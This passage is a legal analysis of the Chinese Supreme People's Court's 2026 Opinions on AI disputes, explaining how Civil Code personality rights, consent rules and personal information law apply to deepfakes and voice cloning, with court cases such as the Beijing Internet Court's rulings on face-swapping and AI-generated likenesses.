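# Deepfakes and voice cloning without consent under the Chinese Supreme People's Court's 2026 Opinions on AI disputes

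## What the Supreme People's Court issued and what force it has

In one kind of fraud, a scammer uses software to imitate a relative's face and voice on a video call and asks for money urgently. Face-swapping software fits one person's face onto moving images of another. A voice-cloning model learns from recordings how someone speaks, then reads out any text in that voice. A few photographs and a few dozen seconds of recorded speech are enough, according to *法治护航 让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua.

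Such a call harms both the person who loses money and the relative whose face and voice a stranger has used to deceive them. Fraud was a crime in China long before AI. Civil law governs what the relative can claim from the maker of the copy, or from the companies whose services helped to make and spread it. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, told the country's judges how to handle such claims. Its guidance, the *Opinions on Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence in Accordance with the Law* (the Opinions), covers AI disputes in general.

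### The document

The Opinions are numbered Fa Fa [2026] No. 10. Tao Kaiyuan, a vice-president of the Court, presented them at a press conference (Supreme People's Court, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》*, 2026). Zhou Jiahai and Si Yanli, the head and deputy head of the Court's Research Office, joined Tao to answer questions, as did Li Jian, the chief judge of the Court's Third Civil Division, which handles intellectual property.

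The Opinions contain 24 articles in five parts. Articles 1 and 2 set out aims and principles. Articles 3 to 11 deal with civil wrongs, from copied faces to accidents involving self-driving cars, and Articles 12 to 16 with intellectual property. Articles 17 to 20 cover court procedure and crime. Articles 21 to 24 concern the courts' own work, such as mediation, research and cooperation with other authorities. Only Article 4 is devoted to copied faces and voices, but several other articles will also apply to a claimant's case.

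| Article | Subject | Bearing on a copied face or voice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Fault | The defendant must be at fault, unless a statute provides otherwise |
| 4 | Faces, names, voices, reputation, the dead | The basis for most claims over a fake |
| 6 | Personal information in AI training | When a developer may train on information that is already public |
| 7 | Generative AI services | When the service provider is liable, and when the user is |
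| 8 | Personality-rights injunctions | Court orders to stop a fake quickly |
| One of 9 to 11 | Consumers | Punitive damages where a seller defrauds buyers with a fake celebrity |
| 17 to 19 | Fact-finding, evidence and filings | Technical help for the court; sanctions for AI-made evidence |
| 20 | Crime | Prosecution for fraud, insult or defamation committed with AI |

The procedural articles matter here because a deepfake can be evidence in a case as well as its subject. Article 17 requires judges to guide the parties in proving the disputed facts and to call on people such as appraisers and technical investigators on technical points. People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026), a summary in the Court's own newspaper, adds that parties who use AI to write their filings must disclose this and ensure the content is accurate. Anyone who fabricates evidence with AI risks compulsory measures or,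 in serious cases, prosecution.

In the preamble, the Court names eight statutes as its basis, none of which is a law about AI: the Civil Code, the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Copyright Law, the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, the Consumer Rights Protection Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Civil Procedure Law.

### Why the guidance came before an AI law

China has no general AI law, though the government has planned one for some time. The State Council's 2024 legislative plan listed a draft for submission to the national legislature, according to the Beijing Lawyers Association (北京市律师协会) report *人工智能对律师法律服务的影响* (2024). Drafting still lay ahead in June 2026, judging by *中国人工智能立法* (2026), an essay on how such a law should work.

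Susan Finder, a legal scholar who writes the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, gives a practical and a political reason for the Opinions in *Supreme People's Court's AI Policy Document* (2026). Judges were seeing more AI cases and needed consistent guidance, but had no statute to turn to. The Party leadership had also made AI governance a priority, and the current five-year plan calls for better AI laws and policies.

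The Supreme People's Court says its approach is to make full use of existing law. In *规则转译* (2026), a commentary in Legal Daily (法治日报), law professor Sun Haoliang compares this to translation because the Court restates established rules for new situations without building a separate system for AI. That is a fair description of Article 4. The right to sue over unauthorized use of a portrait predates generative AI, and the article applies it to computer-generated likenesses.

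The Court set up a drafting group in 2025, led by the Research Office with a large contribution from the Third Civil Division, and announced the project in April 2026. Cao (2026), in *China's supreme court drafts guidelines to tackle AI disputes*, reported from the announcement that Chinese courts concluded 908 disputes over data ownership and transactions in 2025, up 25.6 percent. Accounts of the Opinions sometimes cite this figure, but it does not measure how many people sue over deepfakes.

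People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) describes the drafting in unusual detail. The drafting group reviewed the most common AI questions on the Court's question-and-answer platform, studied foreign law and cases in the national case database, and consulted local courts, industry, scholars and government departments. Finder points out that it did not consult the general public. The adjudication committee, the Court's highest body for deciding legal questions, then read the draft line by line and asked for changes. In two changes relevant to fakes, the drafters added protection for the dead to Article 4, with "AI resurrection" in mind, and added Article 20 on crime.

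### Opinions, judicial interpretations and typical cases

The Supreme People's Court issues several kinds of document, which differ considerably in force. The strongest is the judicial interpretation, a formal text that courts apply and cite as law. An April 2026 interpretation on punitive damages in intellectual property cases has the usual features: a number in the "Fa Shi" series (*shi* is short for "interpretation"), the session of the adjudication committee that adopted it (the 1,972nd), and an effective date, 1 May 2026 (Supreme People's Court, 2026). The legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission reviews judicial interpretations and may require amendments, as Finder explains in Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Remarks on the Amended Arbitration Law*. The Court sometimes also seeks public comment, as it did for about three weeks when drafting an interpretation of the Company Law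 in 2025 (Supreme People's Court Monitor, 2025).

The Opinions rank below judicial interpretations, in a class that lawyers call policy documents or normative documents and that is identifiable by the "Fa Fa" number. Review by the adjudication committee does not distinguish the two classes, since the committee also considered the Opinions. Zhao writes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the Opinions create no new law but guide courts in applying existing laws. Finder attributes the Court's choice of the weaker form to speed, since judicial interpretations are meant to last and often take a long time to draft, which makes them a poor fit for AI.

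The difference affects how judges can cite a document. Under citation rules that the Court issued in 2009, a civil judgment must cite statutes, legislative interpretations or judicial interpretations as its legal basis. It may also cite administrative and local regulations where they apply. Judges may use other normative documents only in their reasoning, and in 2018 the Court confirmed that they may use its own policy documents this way.

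If the relative from the video call sues the person who made the fake, a judge who rules for the relative must cite the Civil Code, which protects portraits and voices and makes people liable for harm they cause through fault. The judge can also use Article 4 of the Opinions to explain why those rules cover a computer-generated face. Without the Opinions, the relative would still have a claim, though it might be harder to argue.

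The Opinions will probably influence judges more than their formal rank suggests. A trial judge who ignores them can expect the losing side to raise them on appeal, before judges who have received the same guidance. The Court also wants more uniform results. In Article 22 it calls for fuller use of the national case database, and it encourages higher courts to take over cases that could settle a rule. Zhao, who advises companies, says the Opinions have "significant practical authority".

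Typical cases, which are decided cases that a court publishes as examples, are weaker still and have no binding force. Guiding cases are different because the adjudication committee approves them, and a former judge whom Finder quotes in Supreme People's Court Monitor calls them "de facto binding". Much of what lawyers know about AI and personality rights in China comes from typical cases.

One example is *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a collection of cases from the Beijing Internet Court (北京互联网法院), which specialises in online disputes. Its first case concerns a picture that a man made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The court held that copyright protected the picture because his choice of prompts and settings reflected his own judgement and taste. When the Supreme People's Court drafted the Opinions, it chose not to answer the question of whether copyright protects such pictures. A lawyer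 can still cite the Beijing case, but no other court has to follow it.

### Why "China bans deepfakes" is wrong

The Opinions do not ban deepfakes, though English-language coverage made it sound as if they did. According to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026), nobody may "create or distribute" a recognisable AI copy of another person without their consent.

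Article 4 is an instruction to judges on how to handle lawsuits. It sets no fine and gives no regulator a new power. The rules on consent do not apply if the person in the video agreed to it or if nobody could recognise a real person in it, and the article also allows for exceptions elsewhere in the law. The phrase "create or distribute" is too broad for faces, because the text concerns a digital likeness that someone generates and then uses or makes public. The article's one general prohibition is that people who process someone's name or portrait with generative AI must not break the law or offend public order and good morals, but this does not ban the technology itself.

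Other parts of Chinese law restrict deepfakes directly. Rules on labelling AI-generated content have applied since September 2025, and a deepfake can be part of a crime. Article 20 creates no new offence, as Finder notes. It refers to cases that existing criminal law already covers.

### When the Opinions took effect

People's Court Daily reports that the Opinions took effect on 7 September 2026, the day the Court released them. The official text gives no start date in its heading or preamble, and the Supreme People's Court's outline of the closing articles mentions no commencement clause, so this report relies on the newspaper for the date.

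The date of the Opinions matters less than the date of a new statute would, because the Civil Code has been in force since 1 January 2021. A person whose face someone copied in 2024 can rely on the Code, and a judge deciding that case now can use the Opinions to help explain what the Code already required.

### What the Court left open

The Court deliberately left some questions out. Li Jian named two of them, according to *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (刘, 2026), a report in China Youth Daily. One is whether copyright can protect AI-generated content, and the other is how the law should treat developers who train models on other people's works without permission. Li said that opinions had differed widely during the drafting.

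Both are copyright questions, which mostly don't matter to a person whose face appears in a fake but do matter to voice actors. Suppose a company trains a model on an actor's audiobooks and sells a synthetic voice that listeners recognise. The actor can rely on Article 4 to protect the voice. The Court declined to settle whether training on the recordings also infringes copyright, so the publisher who owns them may be in a weaker position than the actor.

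According to People's Court Daily, the drafters told the adjudication committee that the Court will first address the gaps through guidance in reference cases and answers on its question-and-answer platform, and will make rules once it has more experience. The Court has set no date for those rules.

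## The personality rights behind the rules

Under Article 4 of the Opinions, a fake can violate a living person's rights to their name, portrait or reputation, or their interests in their voice. All four come from Book Four of the Civil Code.

The legislature could build most of the Code from earlier statutes on subjects such as contract and marriage, but for Book Four it had no single statute on personality rights to start from. According to China Justice Observer, a website on Chinese law, the drafters worked from existing laws, regulations and judicial interpretations. They were considering deepfakes well before generative AI became a consumer product. TechNode's *China Prohibits ‘Deepfake’ AI Face Swapping Techniques* (April 2019) reported that the draft treated using technology to forge a person's likeness as a possible violation of portrait rights.

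A year later, the legislature received an official explanation of the draft, printed in the Chongqing newspaper 重庆日报 (2020). The explanation gives "deep forgery" of faces and voices as the reason for banning forged portraits in Article 1019 and protecting voice in Article 1023. When the Court applies these articles to AI, it is using them for the purpose the legislature intended.

### The general clause

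Article 990 of the National People's Congress' *Civil Code of the People's Republic of China* (2020) lists personality rights, including the rights to name, portrait, reputation and privacy, and ends the list with "and the like". It then adds that people have other personality rights and interests "arising from personal liberty and human dignity". Lawyers call this addition the general clause because it lets a court protect aspects of a person that the list leaves out.

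When a face is copied, a judge can rely on the right to portrait, so the general clause is only a fallback. It matters more for voice, which is not on the list of named rights. It might also help protect things that AI can now imitate but no article mentions, such as someone's gestures or writing style.

Article 992 provides that nobody can waive, transfer or inherit a personality right, but Article 993 lets a person authorise others to use their name or portrait, unless the law or the nature of the right rules this out. A film star can therefore allow a company to use an AI version of their face for a year, but cannot sell the right to the face itself. Because relatives cannot inherit a dead person's personality rights, they need a claim of their own, which Article 994 gives them.

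### Name and portrait

Article 1012 lets people choose, use and change their names, and let others use them. Article 1014 forbids interfering with a person's name, misappropriating it or impersonating the person. Opening an account in another person's name and passing it off as that person's can violate this article even if the account shows no face. Article 1017 extends the protection to pen names, stage names and screen names, but only if the name is well known and its use by someone else would confuse the public. A popular streamer whose fans know only a screen name could use Article 1017 against anyone trading under that name with an AI double, though a streamer with forty followers probably could not.

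Article 1018 defines a portrait as an external image, on a medium such as video, sculpture or drawing, by which a specific person "can be identified". (Some translations use "likeness" for the Chinese word, *xiaoxiang*.) If a drawing can be a portrait, so can a picture that a model generates without copying any one photograph. The definition does not mention a face, so a body or a silhouette might also qualify if people recognise whose it is. A realistic face that resembles no particular person is not a portrait. Article 4's condition that a digital likeness must be identifiable comes from this definition.

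Article 1019 then sets out what other people may not do:

- They may not violate a person's portrait right by vilifying or defacing an image, or by forging one with information technology.
- Unless the law provides otherwise, they may not make, use or publish someone's portrait without consent.
- If they own the copyright in a portrait, as a photographer often does, they still need the sitter's consent to publish, copy or exhibit it.

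The Code's consent rule covers more than Article 4 of the Opinions, because making an image without consent breaches the Code even if nobody uses or publishes it. If a student generated a recognisable fake of a classmate and kept it on a laptop, the classmate would have to rely on Article 1019 alone, and would first have to find out that the image existed.

The rule for copyright owners matters because the copyright in many pictures of people belongs to someone other than the person shown. A photo agency can license the copyright in a portrait to an advertiser, but that licence does not permit the advertiser to animate the face.

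### Use for profit under the older law

Before the Code, a 1986 statute called the General Principles of the Civil Law governed the use of portraits. Its Article 100 gave citizens the right of portrait and barred anyone from using a citizen's portrait "for profits" without consent, according to China Daily's English text, *General Principles of the Civil Law of the People's Republic of China* (2016).

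This wording suited the disputes of its time, such as a shop that put a stranger's photograph in an advertisement, but it suits deepfakes badly. For example, a man might make a fake sexual image of a former partner and send it to their friends without earning anything from it. The only express ban, on using a portrait for profit, would not have covered him. The former partner could have argued that the first sentence of Article 100 granted a right of portrait without mentioning profit. A claim under Article 101, which prohibited insult and libel, was safer, though it required proving damage to reputation.

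The Code removed the profit requirement and made consent the test. It also extended the ban on using a portrait to cover making and publishing one, and Article 1018 defined "portrait", which the old statute had not done. The former partner can now sue over the image itself, without having to show what the friends thought of it.

People who post AI copies online don't always seem to know this, and many label their videos "non-commercial" or "for study and exchange". Mi Saijun, a lawyer in Hubei, told xdplus.cn (2026) that such a label is no defence to a claim over a cloned voice if the use goes beyond what the law permits. The same reasoning applies to faces. Profit can still affect the outcome, because under Article 998 courts must consider the purpose of the act, along with its methods, its consequences, the reach of the harm, the degree of fault and the occupations of both sides.

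### Uses that need no consent

Some uses of a portrait would be impossible if everyone in the picture had to agree. Article 1020 lists five that need no consent, provided that the user acts reasonably:

| Permitted use | Limit |
|---|---|
| Personal study, art appreciation, classroom teaching or scientific research | Only images that the person has already made public, and only as far as necessary |
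| News reporting | Only where the portrait is unavoidable |
| A state body carrying out its legal duties | Only as far as necessary |
| Showing a particular public place | Only where the portrait is unavoidable |
| Protecting the public interest, or the lawful interests of the person shown | No further limit beyond reasonableness |

The Chinese text joins the two purposes in the last row with "or", but the English translation uses "and", which would make the exception very narrow.

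Few deepfakes fit this list. A broadcaster that shows a few seconds of one in a report about fraud has a good case under the news exception. A teacher could probably show one in a lesson on media literacy, if the person's image was already public. The exception for study and teaching covers only the use of existing public images, while the other four also cover making and publishing new ones. A fan who generates and posts a new video of an actor will therefore struggle to defend it as art appreciation.

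The list has no exception for satire or parody, its most awkward omission, so someone who makes an obviously comic fake of a public figure would have to argue that it serves the public interest. Article 999 helps a little by allowing reasonable use of names, portraits and personal information in news reporting and "supervision of public opinion", the Chinese legal term for public scrutiny by the media and others. It applies only to use in the public interest, and the user is liable for unreasonable harm.

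It is also unclear whether Article 1020 can ever excuse a forgery. The article removes the need for consent, but the ban on vilifying or forging a portrait is in a separate sentence of Article 1019 that does not mention consent. A defendant who had made someone appear to say something they never said would be unwise to rely on the exceptions.

### Why voice is an interest

The Code protects voice in one sentence. Under the second paragraph of Article 1023, courts apply the portrait rules to a natural person's voice *mutatis mutandis* (with the necessary changes). No article of the Code declares a right to voice, and the Opinions follow the same approach. Article 4 of the Opinions refers to the rights to name and portrait, but for voice it uses *quanyi*, a looser word that covers interests as well as rights.

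The official explanation of the draft gives no reason for not granting a full right to one's voice. One likely reason is that a voice is harder than a face to tie to one person. Readers asked xdplus.cn in March 2026 how anyone could prove whose voice it is when a voice has no distinct features as a face does. Voices also change with age, illness and training, and strangers can sound alike.

A person who holds only an interest, rather than a full right, can still sue, because Article 1165, the Civil Code's general rule on fault, protects both. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for Yin, a voice-over artist whose AI-processed voice had appeared in audiobooks without her consent. China Daily's *SPC upholds voice rights, curbs AI misuse* (2025) reported that the Supreme People's Court later published the ruling as a typical case.

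A judge gets to the result differently, by asking at each step whether a rule about images makes sense for sound. Identifiability transfers easily, with listeners in place of viewers. So does the rule on copyright owners, since a publisher that owns a recording is in much the same position as a photographer. It is harder to picture what "defacing" a voice would mean.

Liu Jingqi (2025), a legal scholar at Wuhan University, explains how courts should apply the portrait rules to voice in *声音保护“参照适用”的教义解释*. Liu accepts that "voice" in Article 1023 means a voice interest and that the reference to portrait cannot turn it into a named right. Otherwise, Liu would have courts apply the portrait rules by default and depart from them only where voice differs in how people violate it or in the rank of its protection. In those cases, judges would weigh the factors in Article 998. A judge might then give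 weight to the claimant's speaking for a living, or to the defendant's having cloned only a few words.

Liu's reading also settles whether a voice actor who signs a bad contract can use the rules that favour people who license their portraits. The first paragraph of Article 1023 extends the rules on portrait licences to "name or the like", while the paragraph on voice mentions only "protection". On a narrow reading, the actor could not use those rules. Liu reads "protection" to include everything except the status of the right, which would let the actor use them. This seems the better view, because voice actors sign far more contracts about their voices than most people sign about their faces, and it would be odd for the law to protect them from strangers but not from bad terms in their own contracts.

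### Reputation

Article 1024 forbids insult and defamation. It defines reputation as society's evaluation of a person's moral character, prestige, talent and credit. Both companies and individuals have a right to reputation, but only a natural person has a portrait or a voice.

Reputation and portrait rights protect against different harms, and a fake can cause either one alone. An advertisement in which a deepfake of a doctor gives sound advice may not harm the doctor's reputation, but it uses the doctor's face without consent. A chatbot's false statement that the doctor lost their licence damages the doctor's reputation without showing their face. In the fraudulent video call, the relative's portrait claim is simple, but a reputation claim would depend on whether the call made anyone think less of the relative.

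### Consent as a licence and consent to data processing

The rules described so far all depend on consent. Shen Weixing, who heads an institute for AI and law at Tsinghua University, summed up the Opinions in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) as allowing people to use someone's name, portrait or voice only with authorisation. Chinese law has two forms of authorisation, and a company that builds a digital likeness will often need both.

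A **licence** under the Civil Code is permission to use a name, portrait or voice. The parties can agree on almost any scope, but the Code favours the person portrayed. If they dispute the meaning of a clause on the use of a portrait, Article 1021 requires the court to read it in that person's favour. Under Article 1022, if the contract sets no term, either side can end it at any time by giving reasonable notice. If it sets a term, the person portrayed can end it early with just cause, but must compensate the other side for its loss unless the cause was outside that person's control.

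A company cannot rely on an older permission to cover AI use. In Yin's case, the defendants cited rights in her recordings. According to Marks & Clerk, an intellectual property firm, the court found that a general copyright licence is not enough and that commercial AI use of a voice needs specific and explicit authorisation.

The requirement for **separate consent** comes from data protection law. The National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) has stricter rules for sensitive personal information, which Article 28 defines as information whose leak or misuse could easily harm a person's dignity, safety or property. This includes biometric data and any information about a child under 14. An organisation may process such data only for a specific purpose, when necessary and under strict protective measures. Article 29 requires it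 to obtain the person's separate consent, so general agreement to a long set of terms is not enough. Under Article 30, it must also explain why the processing is necessary and how it affects the person. For a child under 14, a parent or guardian must consent. If the person withdraws consent, Article 47 requires the organisation to delete the data or, where deletion is technically difficult, stop all processing except secure storage.

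Article 14 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires companies that offer tools for editing faces or voices to prompt their users to notify the person whose data they are editing and to get that person's "independent consent". This wording comes from the translation reproduced in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), and the Chinese term is the same as for separate consent. The Cyberspace Administration of China and two ministries issued the provisions in November 2022, and they took effect on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the regulators' term for technology that generates or alters text, images, sound or video, including face-swapping and voice conversion.

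Han Kun Law Offices (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, advises companies to meet this duty with a separate consent pop-up in the editing process. The weakness is that only the user sees the pop-up, not the person in the video. Article 14 obliges the company to prompt the user, but not to check whether the user asked that person for consent.

#### When the two come apart

Suppose an actor signs a three-year contract that lets an advertising company generate videos with their face. The contract clearly describes the AI use, so the licence is valid and the actor has no portrait claim. To build the model, the company also extracts a detailed map of the actor's face. It mentions this only in its general privacy terms, which the actor accepted all at once with a single click. The actor never gave separate consent to the processing of this biometric data, so the company has breached the Personal Information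 Protection Law.

Even if a company did everything right at the start, it has to delete the actor's face data if the actor withdraws the data consent after a year, although the contract has two years left. The actor may owe compensation under the Civil Code if there was no good reason to leave. Neither law sets out how to reconcile these rules. Draft rules on digital humans, which regulators published in April 2026, lean towards protecting the right to withdraw consent. Han Kun reports that they would require a company to deregister a digital human once the real person withdraws consent.

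Courts already treat portrait rights and personal data as separate questions. In June 2024 the Beijing Internet Court decided claims by two women, Liao and Wu, against the operator of a face-swapping app. Global Times' *Beijing court rules 'face-swapping' app infringed on personal information* (2024) reports that the app had used their video footage. China Daily adds that both women were popular models for videos in ancient Chinese style, and that users could pay to put their own faces into templates made from those videos.

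The women had given neither form of consent, but they lost their portrait rights claims because viewers could not identify them from the rest of the footage once the app had replaced their faces. They won their personal information claims because the operator had processed footage containing their faces without permission. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) notes that the operator was liable even though it had hired another company to do the face-swapping.

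#### Whether a public photograph is sensitive

Nobody seriously disputes the assumption in the actor's case that a map of a face is biometric data. It is less clear whether an ordinary photograph on social media is too. Article 27 of the Personal Information Protection Law lets organisations process information that a person has already made public, within reason and unless the person refuses, but they need consent if the processing could significantly affect that person. Article 6 of the Opinions applies this rule to AI training. If every picture of a face is sensitive information, separate consent may be necessary even when the picture is already public.

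The intellectual property lawyer You Yunting (游, 2026) sets out two readings in *最高法AI新规给大模型训练开了口子*. Under the strict one, faces and voices are biometric information, so a developer always needs separate consent. Under the other, whether they are sensitive depends on the context. A holiday snapshot is ordinary information while people only look at it, but becomes sensitive when someone uses it to recognise a particular person or in a way that harms their dignity. You Yunting thinks that the Supreme People's Court favours the second reading in its commentary on the Opinions but cannot say so openly because the statute is so strict.

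The disagreement matters less for deepfakes of a particular person, because both readings seem to require separate consent. You's example of a riskier use is training a model to match a face to a name and produce new expressions for it, which is roughly what a deepfake tool does. The readings differ over developers who collect millions of public photographs to teach a model what faces look like in general. You doubts that the distinction will hold even for them, because a model trained for that general purpose can easily learn to reproduce individuals.

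### Dignity and commercial value

Copying someone's face can humiliate them and cost them money. Chinese scholars disagree about how far one set of rights can address both harms.

The Code puts dignity first. Article 990 refers to it directly, and the ban on transferring personality rights would make little sense if they were simply property. Scholars disagree about what dignity means here. Many read the general clause through German constitutional theory, which links human dignity to a general freedom to act. Liu Shuchen (劉, 2024), in *對《民法典》第990條第2款“一般人格權”的憲法解讀*, objects that this overlooks China's own constitution. Liu reads its guarantee of personal liberty as protecting a person's inner life and ethical relationships, and its guarantee of dignity as protecting how a person appears in society, including outward characteristics and standing.

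That account explains why a deepfake can wrong someone who has lost no money and whose friends all know it is false, because a stranger has still taken control of how that person appears to others. It also explains why a private individual has the same claim as a celebrity.

The commercial value of a face or voice matters more when the claimant earns a living from it. A study by the China Trademark Association, *人格标识商品化权研究* (2026), describes how advertisers turned the names, portraits and voices of public figures into assets with a market value. It traces the idea to the American right of publicity and the 1953 case *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps Chewing Gum*, and compares the law in the United States, Japan and Germany. The study considers whether China should create a separate right to commercialise these features, but suggests protecting their commercial value through the Anti-Unfair Competition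 Law instead.

Peng Chengxin and Li Dongyu (2025) see less need to look outside the Code. In *人格权法自主知识创新的理论基础与制度表达*, they distinguish legal personality, which makes someone a subject of the law, from the personality rights that person holds. They consider it one of the Code's innovations to separate personal from property aspects when others use a person's identifying features, especially personal information. A person can then license their voice for money without selling their status as a person.

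Peng and Li's view is enough for most victims of deepfakes, because the person in the video can sue under the Code for harm to feelings or income. The Trademark Association's proposal is more useful to businesses. Suppose a company pays for the exclusive right to use a singer's synthetic voice, and a rival clones the same voice. The singer can sue the rival, but the company has only a contract with the singer, because Article 992 prevents it from acquiring the personality right. The company would probably need competition law to sue the rival itself.

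## Copying a person's face or name

A living person who sues over a copied face or name has to show four things to benefit from Article 4 of the Opinions. Under the Supreme People's Court's text, they are that:

- the person did not consent
- the defendant used AI to process the person's name, portrait or similar features
- this produced a digital likeness that identifies the person
- the defendant used the likeness or made it public

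Courts should then uphold the claim "unless the law provides otherwise". Article 3 also requires fault, which is obvious when someone set out to copy a particular person but not when a company says the resemblance was accidental.

A claimant who cannot show all four may still win, because the Civil Code applies whether or not AI was used. If someone pastes a colleague's face into a photograph by hand, the colleague can sue under Article 1019 of the Code without relying on Article 4.

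### Consent and processing

Nobody can easily prove that they never agreed to something, so in practice the defendant has to produce a licence. Some licences for AI likenesses are now very specific. The actress Joey Wong (王祖贤), who left the screen 22 years ago, licensed her face as it looked between the ages of 20 and 30 to a NetEase game, according to the entertainment trade press article *从吴启华到王祖贤，AI肖像授权这门生意没那么简单* (骨朵网络影视, 2026). The actor Lawrence Ng (吴启华), 62, licensed his face as it looked at 20 to a company making a film with the young Ng in the lead.

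A narrow licence makes a later claim easier. If the game company generated Wong's likeness at age 60, or passed her likeness to a cosmetics brand, it would probably be acting without consent. Extras are in a weaker position because, as 骨朵网络影视 notes, producers often buy their likenesses cheaply in a single package. An extra who has signed such a contract can dispute little except what its wording covers.

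Claimants can also find it hard to prove that the defendant processed their portrait, since only the defendant knows which pictures and prompts went into the model. They will often have to rely on a close match between their face and the generated one as evidence.

### Use, publication and fakes kept in private

The Chinese wording of the last element is 并使用、公开. 并 means "and", 使用 means "use", and 公开 means "make public". The enumeration comma (、) between the last two words separates items in a list and can mean either "and" or "or". People's Court Daily repeats the phrase without explaining it. The English summary in Newsgd's *China's top court issues guidelines for AI disputes, targeting deepfakes, price discrimination* leaves the element out, as if generating a recognisable avatar were enough.

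Under Article 4, a claimant probably has to prove either use or publication, not both. If both were required, the article would not cover a person whose face a scammer copied to deceive a relative on a video call, because the scammer never published it. The Court is very unlikely to have meant to exclude such a familiar kind of deepfake. The article separates use and publication with a comma, as it does in "name, portrait", and it would make no sense to require a scammer to copy both a name and a portrait. Article 1019 of the Code also lists making, using and publishing a portrait this way, and each of them is a separate wrong.

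"Use or publication" is the better reading. The one argument against it is that the drafters could have written out the Chinese word for "or" (或者) here, as they did elsewhere in Article 4, where they describe improper conduct or false statements through a likeness.

On either reading of Article 4, generating a person's likeness is not enough to infringe. The article's rule for voices doesn't include the additional requirement, so a synthetic voice can infringe as soon as someone generates it.

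The gap matters most for sexual images. "Undressing" software takes an ordinary photograph and generates a naked body beneath the face. According to 央视新闻's *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？最高法发文明确* (2026), Si Yanli of the Supreme People's Court cited such software as one of the reasons for the new rules, after the media exposed a trade in "one-click undressing" programs and tutorials.

Suppose a man runs a colleague's photograph through such a program and views the result privately, without publishing it. A court could call viewing the image a use, but the use requirement would then exclude almost nothing, because people rarely generate pictures without looking at them. The colleague, like the classmate whose fake stays on a student's laptop, has a safer claim under Article 1019.

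The Personal Information Protection Law is less useful against the man himself, because Article 72 exempts people who handle information for personal or family affairs. The company that runs the software could not rely on that exemption.

One case in the Beijing Internet Court's 2025 collection comes close to this situation. Cheng and Sun belonged to the same WeChat group for photographers. Sun used AI to turn Cheng's profile photograph into an anime-style picture in revealing clothes and posted it to the group. Cheng repeatedly told Sun to stop, but Sun carried on and sent Cheng more pictures by private message, showing a body with bare breasts, wooden legs and sometimes three arms.

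The court found that the pictures in the group violated Cheng's rights to portrait and reputation. For the pictures that only Cheng received, it relied on the general personality right, because they were bound to humiliate Cheng and so violated Cheng's dignity. Sun had to apologise publicly and pay compensation for mental harm.

The court could perhaps have applied the ban on making portraits to the private messages as well. It relied on dignity instead, which suggests that judges do this when a fake has no audience. Someone who finds such images of themselves on a colleague's phone would therefore do well to plead both portrait rights and dignity.

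### Who has to recognise the person

A likeness must be identifiable, but Article 4 does not say who has to be able to identify it. Ruan (2026), in *Determining Identifiability of Portraits in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, criticises the existing approach, in which judges weigh all the circumstances together. Ruan thinks it leaves too much to the individual judge and overlooks the different interests that portrait rights protect. The article proposes a separate standard for each:

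| Interest | Who must recognise the image |
|---|---|
| Dignity | The claimant |
| Identity | People who know the claimant and are sure it can be nobody else |
| Commercial value | The general public, at once and without the original beside it |

The proposal fits Cheng's case well. Cheng's own recognition would be enough for the private messages, and the group's recognition would be enough for the pictures posted in the group. The proposal would also stop a celebrity from claiming a large licence fee for a face that only close friends could recognise. But it is a scholar's proposal, and the rulings below do not use it.

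#### An exact face swap

A face-swapped video combines one person's face with another person's body and performance. The person whose face appears will rarely have trouble proving that they are identifiable, because the swap is meant to show that face.

In June 2025 the Supreme People's Court published a typical case in which a software company developed a face-swapping app using the portrait of a person named Peng. The court held that this infringed Peng's portrait rights, according to China Justice Observer's *SPC Releases Typical Cases on AI Voice, Face-Swapping & Cyberbullying* (2025).

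Some defendants argue that they swapped faces for fun and not for profit, Judge Zhao Qi of the Beijing Internet Court told Cao (2026) in *Face-off over AI dramas' illegal use of personality rights*. She responded that the Civil Code prohibits publicly broadcasting someone's facial features without permission. She also called the distinction between personal use and public distribution "crucial", because distribution can affect the person much more. That difference is a good reason to treat a face swap made as a private joke more leniently, but it does not make the swap lawful.

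An "AI-generated" label does not solve the problem either. It may stop viewers from believing the video, but they will still recognise the face.

#### An altered face

Zhao Qi also decided a dispute over an inexact copy of a face. An actress found her likeness on a character in a short drama, a series with episodes of a few minutes each. Viewers were discussing her role online, though she had not taken part in the series. She sued the production company and the operator of the video platform that carried it.

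*Beijing Internet Court sides with actress in AI dispute* (Cao, 2026) reported in March that the court found face-swapping in two segments of the 44-episode drama. The production company said the resemblance was a statistically probable coincidence. It said it had used prompts such as "pretty journalist", had never referred to the actress, and had quickly removed the segment when she complained. When the court asked the company to demonstrate the process, it could not, and blamed technical and account problems.

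The judge held that a face slightly different from the original still infringes if the public can recognise the person. She relied on the strong resemblance and on public comments that named the actress. Because the company failed to reproduce its process, its claim of coincidence had no support. The platform was also liable for failing to review the series. Both companies had to apologise and pay compensation.

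*AI换脸拟声、AI复活逝者，最高法划红线了！* (2026), a commentary in the Communist Party's main newspaper, 人民日报, says the ruling means that producers cannot infringe people's rights and call it a "technical coincidence". That is right about this producer, which had no evidence for its explanation, but the ruling gives less guidance on genuine coincidences.

A model that generates thousands of faces will sometimes produce one that resembles a real person by chance. It may also have learned a famous actress's face from public pictures and produce a close likeness when a user asks only for a pretty journalist. The dispute would then be mainly about fault. A producer that had kept its prompts and reference pictures could show that it never meant to copy the actress, but that would not excuse leaving the face online after she complained.

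Her fame helped her because strangers recognised her and said so in public. A private person with the same complaint would probably need friends or colleagues as witnesses. Under Ruan's standards, their testimony would support a claim to protect the person's identity, but not a claim for the commercial value of the face.

#### A lookalike avatar

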